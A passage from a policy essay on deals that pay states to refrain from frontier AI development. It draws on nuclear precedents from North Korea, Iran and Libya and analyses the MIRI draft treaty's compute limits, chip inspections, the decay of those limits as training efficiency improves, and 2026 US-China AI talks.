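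The trade ban raises the question of coercion. A state that refuses an ordinary offer is no worse off than before, but under Forethought's rules a state that insisted on building frontier AI would lose all AI-related trade. If AI becomes as important as the proposal assumes, few governments could accept that loss. Forethought intends the ban to secure minimal safety standards from states that do not want to join. How fair it is depends on whether one country's frontier programme endangers the others. If it does, the ban resembles sanctions against a state that endangers its neighbours. If the programme mainly threatens the members' lead, the ban protects a monopoly, which is what Gromyko accused the United States of doing.

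To address the complaint about hierarchy, Article VI of the nuclear treaty promised disarmament talks rather than votes. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, filed cases at the International Court of Justice in 2014 to enforce this obligation. The court dismissed the cases two years later without deciding whether anyone had broken the promise. In 2017 states without nuclear weapons negotiated a treaty banning such weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

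A leader in AI could make a similar promise to slow down, or to share control once the technology was safe, but the wording would matter a great deal. Baruch promised that the United States would give up its bombs when there was an "adequate" system of control, which left room to keep arguing about whether the system was adequate. The Intelsat agreement, by contrast, required the United States to convene new negotiations, and the Europeans got their larger share of the votes within nine years.

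Forethought's draft treaty would also be only an interim arrangement. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This deadline is a clear improvement on Article VI, but by then the leading states might have used AGI to become far stronger, leaving the abstaining states little to bargain with. The abstaining states would do better to ask for votes that shift on fixed dates, beginning while they could still restart their own programmes.

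## Exchanging benefits for restraint that can be checked

Whichever side delivers first risks getting nothing in return. A state that trades its AI programme for later votes, payments or model access has usually stopped work before most of the reward arrives. But if the leader paid everything at the start, the state could take the money and keep building. In nuclear deals with North Korea, Iran and Libya, negotiators tried to reduce this risk with instalments, escrow, penalties fixed in advance, and terms that let the state pause its programme without dismantling it.

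### Who goes first

Suppose a leader agrees to pay a state 40 a year for ten years of restraint. If the leader pays at the end of each year, a default costs the state 40, rather than the 400 it would lose if all payment came after ten years.

If the leader pays in yearly instalments, it gains nothing by paying for the tenth year once it has had that year's restraint. A state that foresees this will not abstain in the tenth year, so the leader has no reason to pay for the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The parties can avoid this by leaving the end date open, so that the leader always has another year of restraint to lose. Or the leader can deposit slightly more than 40 with a third party, which gives the deposit to the state if a payment does not arrive. Defaulting in any year, including the last, then costs the leader more than paying. Without instalments, the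 deposit would have to exceed 400.

Iran and the United States used escrow to end the hostage crisis in January 1981. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria released the money after certifying that the 52 American hostages had left Iran, so the two governments had to trust Algeria and the bank but not each other.

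An AI programme is harder to exchange in equal slices, because it loses value quickly once it stops. In the earlier example, a state with a programme worth 340 could no longer profitably restart it after three years. If the leader defaulted then, the state would have collected only three instalments of 50 and would be 190 short, so it should ask for a deposit of that size. If it had kept its laboratory together and the programme was still worth 190, it would need no deposit. This supports the small, reversible steps that *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends between governments that distrust each other, though the leader gets less restraint from them.

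The essay also suggests agreeing in advance on the penalties for a breach, such as sanctions or the loss of resources held in escrow. Governments that wait until a breach to decide may have other priorities by then, as the United States did when it waived sanctions on Pakistan.

### North Korea's freeze, 1994 to 2002

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that made plutonium, a reprocessing plant, and two larger reactors under construction. It promised to freeze all of them within a month under IAEA inspection and to leave about 8,000 spent fuel rods unprocessed. The United States promised to arrange two light water reactors totaling about 2,000 megawatts, by a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first one was running.

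Each side kept something it could withhold. North Korea stopped its plants at once but did not have to dismantle them until the new reactors were finished. Before it received the reactors' key nuclear components, it had to let the IAEA establish how much plutonium it had made.

North Korea received about 3.5 million tonnes of oil over eight years. Deliveries were often late because Congress had to approve the money each year. Republicans won control of Congress a few weeks after the signing, and many of them disliked the deal. The consortium building the reactors, led by the United States, South Korea and Japan, signed its main construction contract only in December 1999. It poured the first concrete in August 2002, a few months before the target date.

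Meanwhile North Korea had obtained centrifuge technology from Khan, the metallurgist who had copied Urenco's designs, and was secretly working on enrichment. American diplomats confronted it in October 2002 and reported that officials had admitted the programme, which North Korea later denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006.

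The freeze itself held for eight years. Yongbyon produced no plutonium, and North Korea never finished the larger reactors, which could have made enough for dozens of bombs a year. But inspectors watched only the frozen sites, and the Framework covered enrichment only by referring to a 1992 declaration between the two Koreas. It also set no penalty for delivering the promised reactors late or enriching uranium in secret, so each side could treat the other's failure as a reason to abandon the whole agreement. Critics of the American decision say it gave up a working check on plutonium to punish an enrichment effort that was years from producing a weapon. Its defenders reply that continuing to send oil would have rewarded cheating.

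North Korea's plants were halted but not dismantled, which gave it the kind of protection a distrustful state would want. It restarted the reactor within months and said it had reprocessed the stored rods, which held enough plutonium for about half a dozen bombs. By not insisting on dismantling, the United States had left itself exposed to a quick restart.

### The Iran deal of 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of it for fifteen years. For ten years it would enrich with only about 5,000 of its roughly 19,000 installed centrifuges. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other parties would lift the sanctions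 they had imposed over its nuclear programme.

The opening exchange avoided the long wait that had helped sink the 2009 fuel swap. Iran moved first. It shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015 and removed the core of a reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA certified that Iran had completed its steps, and sanctions relief took effect the same day.

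After that, Iran's reward depended on the American president, who had to renew waivers of American sanctions every few months. President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. European governments wanted to continue, but their companies feared losing the American market. The Europeans set up a payment channel for trade with Iran, which completed one known transaction.

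The deal had a penalty fixed in advance, but it worked only against Iran. Any remaining participant could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto, because Britain, France or the United States could veto the vote Iran needed. Nobody could penalize the United States for leaving. Iran's remedy was to stop complying. It waited a year, then did so in steps from mid-2019, and by April 2021 it was enriching to 60 per cent.

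Britain, France and Germany invoked the penalty clause on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, three weeks before the power to restore them expired. Russia and China refused to recognise them. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran had built up its stock of highly enriched uranium. The clause brought back the sanctions as its drafters intended, but too late to restore any of the limits on Iran's nuclear programme.

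For an AI agreement, the imbalance matters more than the delay. If the recipient loses its benefits when it cheats, the leader should lose something of similar value when it withdraws. A deposit that a third party can hand over without the leader's consent would ensure this, but a clause that takes effect only if the leader's legislature or courts act probably would not.

### Libya's renunciation and what others learned

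Muammar Gaddafi announced in December 2003 that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. That October, the two governments had stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Gaddafi quickly handed over almost everything. In January 2004 American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents, including a bomb design, and a ship took some 1,000 tonnes more in March.

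Libya's reward came more slowly. The United States lifted most trade sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, and foreign oil companies returned. Libyan officials complained that they had received too little. In November 2009 they held up the last shipment of highly enriched spent fuel, one of the few things Libya could still withhold, for about a month.

Libyans rose against Gaddafi in February 2011. NATO aircraft intervened the next month under a Security Council resolution to protect civilians, and rebels killed him in October. The intervention did not break the 2003 deal, because nobody had promised to keep him in power, but other governments still took it as a warning against disarming. In March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament a way of weakening the country before an attack, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi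 for handing over his equipment. When Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, Pyongyang threatened to cancel a planned summit.

The inference is weaker than these leaders made it sound. Libya had never built a working enrichment plant and would probably not have had a bomb by 2011. But a government deciding whether to disarm will think of what happened to Gaddafi and to Ukraine. A state that gives up its whole programme at the start has nothing left to bargain with in a later dispute over something the agreement does not cover.

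### What an abstaining state would have to promise

An offer of benefits in exchange for restraint in AI development has to define restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains an unusually detailed definition. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The draft agreement would bind every state, including the United States and China, and no state would pay another to stop. Its limits are therefore stricter than most such offers would require, but an offer would need clauses on the same subjects.

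Their limits on training are:

- **Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations,** training a new model is illegal.
- **Above 10<sup>23</sup> operations,** further training of a model that existed before the agreement is illegal.
- **Above 10<sup>22</sup> operations,** a developer must submit its code and data beforehand, use only approved methods, and wait for American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve the run in writing.
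- **Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations,** anyone may train without permission.

A training run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would use 500 times as much computation as the highest limit allows. Even DeepSeek-V3, which Chinese developers trained with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, would be illegal. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

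A limit on operations is hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each state would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost a total of about $500,000 in 2025. It would move these clusters into monitored sites, update its register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>.

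Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is nearly impossible to hide and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be difficult to find. On their assumptions about chip speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 12 days, but would need about three years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. Inspectors might therefore miss a breach of the strict limit, but would have a good chance of catching an attempt to match the largest models. An offer meant only to prevent frontier development could set a higher limit and need much less intrusive inspection.

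At declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the computing work to check that nobody was training a prohibited model. Slower connections between chips could also make large training runs impractical. States could request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. This clause would help address the risk of hidden facilities like those North Korea used to enrich uranium.

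Yet a challenge inspection would need the consent of every member of an executive council, initially the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory, a power smaller states would lack. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's intelligence services to watch the other country, and on whistleblowers, who could get asylum in member states. That might satisfy the United States and China, but it would give other countries little independent evidence that the two were complying.

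The most unusual rules concern research. States would ban or monitor work on better training methods for general AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on applications such as diagnosis or drug discovery could continue. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Monitoring so few people may be feasible, but a small group testing an idea on ordinary computers would leave much less evidence than a centrifuge plant.

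### Existing AI and the states outside

A country that signed would keep most of what it uses today. It could run existing models on monitored chips, buy more chips from other members, and train small or specialised models. The nurses' hotline needs about 230 chips, so they would have to sit in a declared data centre. The ministry could still adapt a model for its clinics without asking anyone. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so adapting a model of eight billion weights with a billion tokens of medical text would take

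*6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations*

or about one two-hundredth of the amount that requires approval.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement, and could also cut off those states' use of AI models and rented chips. In a companion post, MIRI proposes banning imports of AI services from non-members and arresting researchers who move abroad to continue banned work. If a state tried to develop superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb them.

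MIRI offers countries that join access to the members' computing clusters, technical assistance for poorer countries, and shared costs, but its draft gives no quantity or date for any of them. Scher and colleagues describe permission to own chips under supervision as an incentive to join, but most countries can already buy chips without joining anything. The offer would let them keep what they already had and threaten them with losing it if they refused. The draft defines the restraint carefully but leaves the benefit vague, as Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

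MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat states that defy such rules. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and years of sanctions and sabotage did not keep Iran from enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable every large cluster it owned. This would stop a state from collecting chips under the agreement and then leaving with them. It would also remove the protection that North Korea had kept, because an abstaining state whose benefits stopped arriving would have no equipment to restart with and could still be attacked. A provider of benefits could set strict exit terms for a state that leaves by choice, but grant the right to restart to a state that an independent body finds has not received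 its promised benefits.

### Why a fixed limit decays

A limit on operations weakens as developers find better methods, because the same result then takes less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a result that takes *C* operations today will, after *t* years, take

*C ÷ g<sup>t</sup>*

If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train now will take a ninth as many, about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, in two years. A limit of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would block that model today but allow an equally capable one in under a year.

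Scher and colleagues take the threefold figure from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and other researchers, most of them at Epoch AI. The study found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. In January 2025, Amodei put the improvement at about fourfold a year. The table applies these rates to a result that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today.

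| Rate of improvement | Yearly factor | Operations needed in two years | Time until 10<sup>24</sup> operations are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8 | 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 7.8 years |
| The figure in the MIRI draft | 3 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.2 years |
| Amodei's estimate | 4 | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 years |
| Halving every five months | 5.3 | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.8 years |

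These rates are averages over past models, and progress can be uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models cut the operations needed about sevenfold, about as much as two years of ordinary progress would. AI systems that help with research could also speed up the trend. Threefold seems about right for recent years. On Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and DeepSeek-V3 outperformed it on most tests about two years later with roughly a seventh as many.

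The chip limit would also become less effective as training methods improve. To keep the same control over what a hidden cluster could produce, inspectors would have to lower the threshold from 16 H100s to about five after one year, to two after two years, and to less than one after three, when they would be monitoring personal computers. Scher and colleagues want to ban research on training methods to prevent this.

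That remedy works only if every leading developer stops. If the United States gives another state benefits for abstaining but continues its own development, American laboratories would keep finding better methods, and some would leak or be published. The abstaining state's old chips would become more useful each year even if it did no research. The United States would have to keep lowering the limit, and the other state would end up giving up more than it had agreed to. Plan A's shared ceiling avoids some of this by slowing the leaders as well.

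Somebody therefore needs authority to revise the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes regular reviews by experts, who would lower the limit accordingly when a new model matched an older one's test scores with less computing. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the limit immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. A state receiving benefits in exchange for restraint should want those benefits to increase on a fixed scale whenever the limit falls. Otherwise the providers could demand more restraint without offering more in return.

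OpenAI proposes limits based on a model's measured ability instead of the computing that went into it. Its preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

*perplexity = e<sup>−(average of ln p)</sup>*

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would score lower. Better training methods would not make a perplexity limit obsolete, because it applies to the trained model's performance. But, like other tests of ability, measuring perplexity requires access to the model, and a state training in secret would not submit one. Scores also depend on the test text, which has to be new to the model. Al Ramiah and colleagues object that tests of ability can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Perplexity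 seems more useful for deciding when to lower a limit on operations than for replacing it.

### What the paying side would have to show

A state that lets inspectors count its chips should be able to check the benefits it receives in return. An agreement could specify how many questions a day the hosted model will answer, how many hours a year it may be out of service, and how many months it may lag behind the leading model. For the hotline, that could mean a million answers a day from a model no more than a year old. An independent monitor could measure all of this and certify delivery each quarter, as the IAEA certified Iran's compliance with its nuclear commitments. A missed target would then release a deposit without anyone having to prove bad faith.

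The leader would also need to show that its laws allowed it to deliver for the whole term. The shipments to Tarapur, the Iranian sanctions waivers and Fable 5 all depended on further decisions by the supplier's government. An export licence covering the full ten years would help, though Congress could still revoke it.

China has asked for a different kind of evidence. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Chinese state television set out two principles for talks in early September. The governments should separate genuine security threats from competition, and the United States should first prove that its rules bind its own companies. The Center, a Washington think tank, thinks the United States has mostly met the second demand, citing the controls on Fable and Mythos, OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6, and an Illinois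 law that requires independent audits of frontier models from 2028. But it also notes that the framework under which Washington reviews new models is secret, so Beijing cannot check it. OpenAI says it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards, and a foreign government would know even less.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American version of the problem on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Each government was asking the other to go first. Later that month they agreed to hold talks on superintelligence, which the White House said would begin by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

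The agenda for the US-China AI talks was modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release and to set up a direct channel to report serious incidents. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

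Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump said they also agreed that minimal safeguards would be good but did not discuss what these would be, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Neither commitment limits training, and neither government has offered to declare its chips.

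These steps could lead to more, since they resemble the early stages of the path that Scher and colleagues sketch, in which the two powers open secure channels and exchange information before they negotiate limits. But three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Access to chips is the benefit Washington would most plausibly offer Beijing for restraint, but Washington was withholding it without saying what restraint would restore it.

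The United States and China already exchange short-term, reversible concessions on other issues. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, so either can let it lapse if the other falls short. An exchange over AI could begin the same way, with a few months of licensed chip sales in return for a register of the largest data centres. Until a similar exchange exists, a smaller state considering an American offer has to assume that China will keep building, and decide what to ask for in return on that basis.
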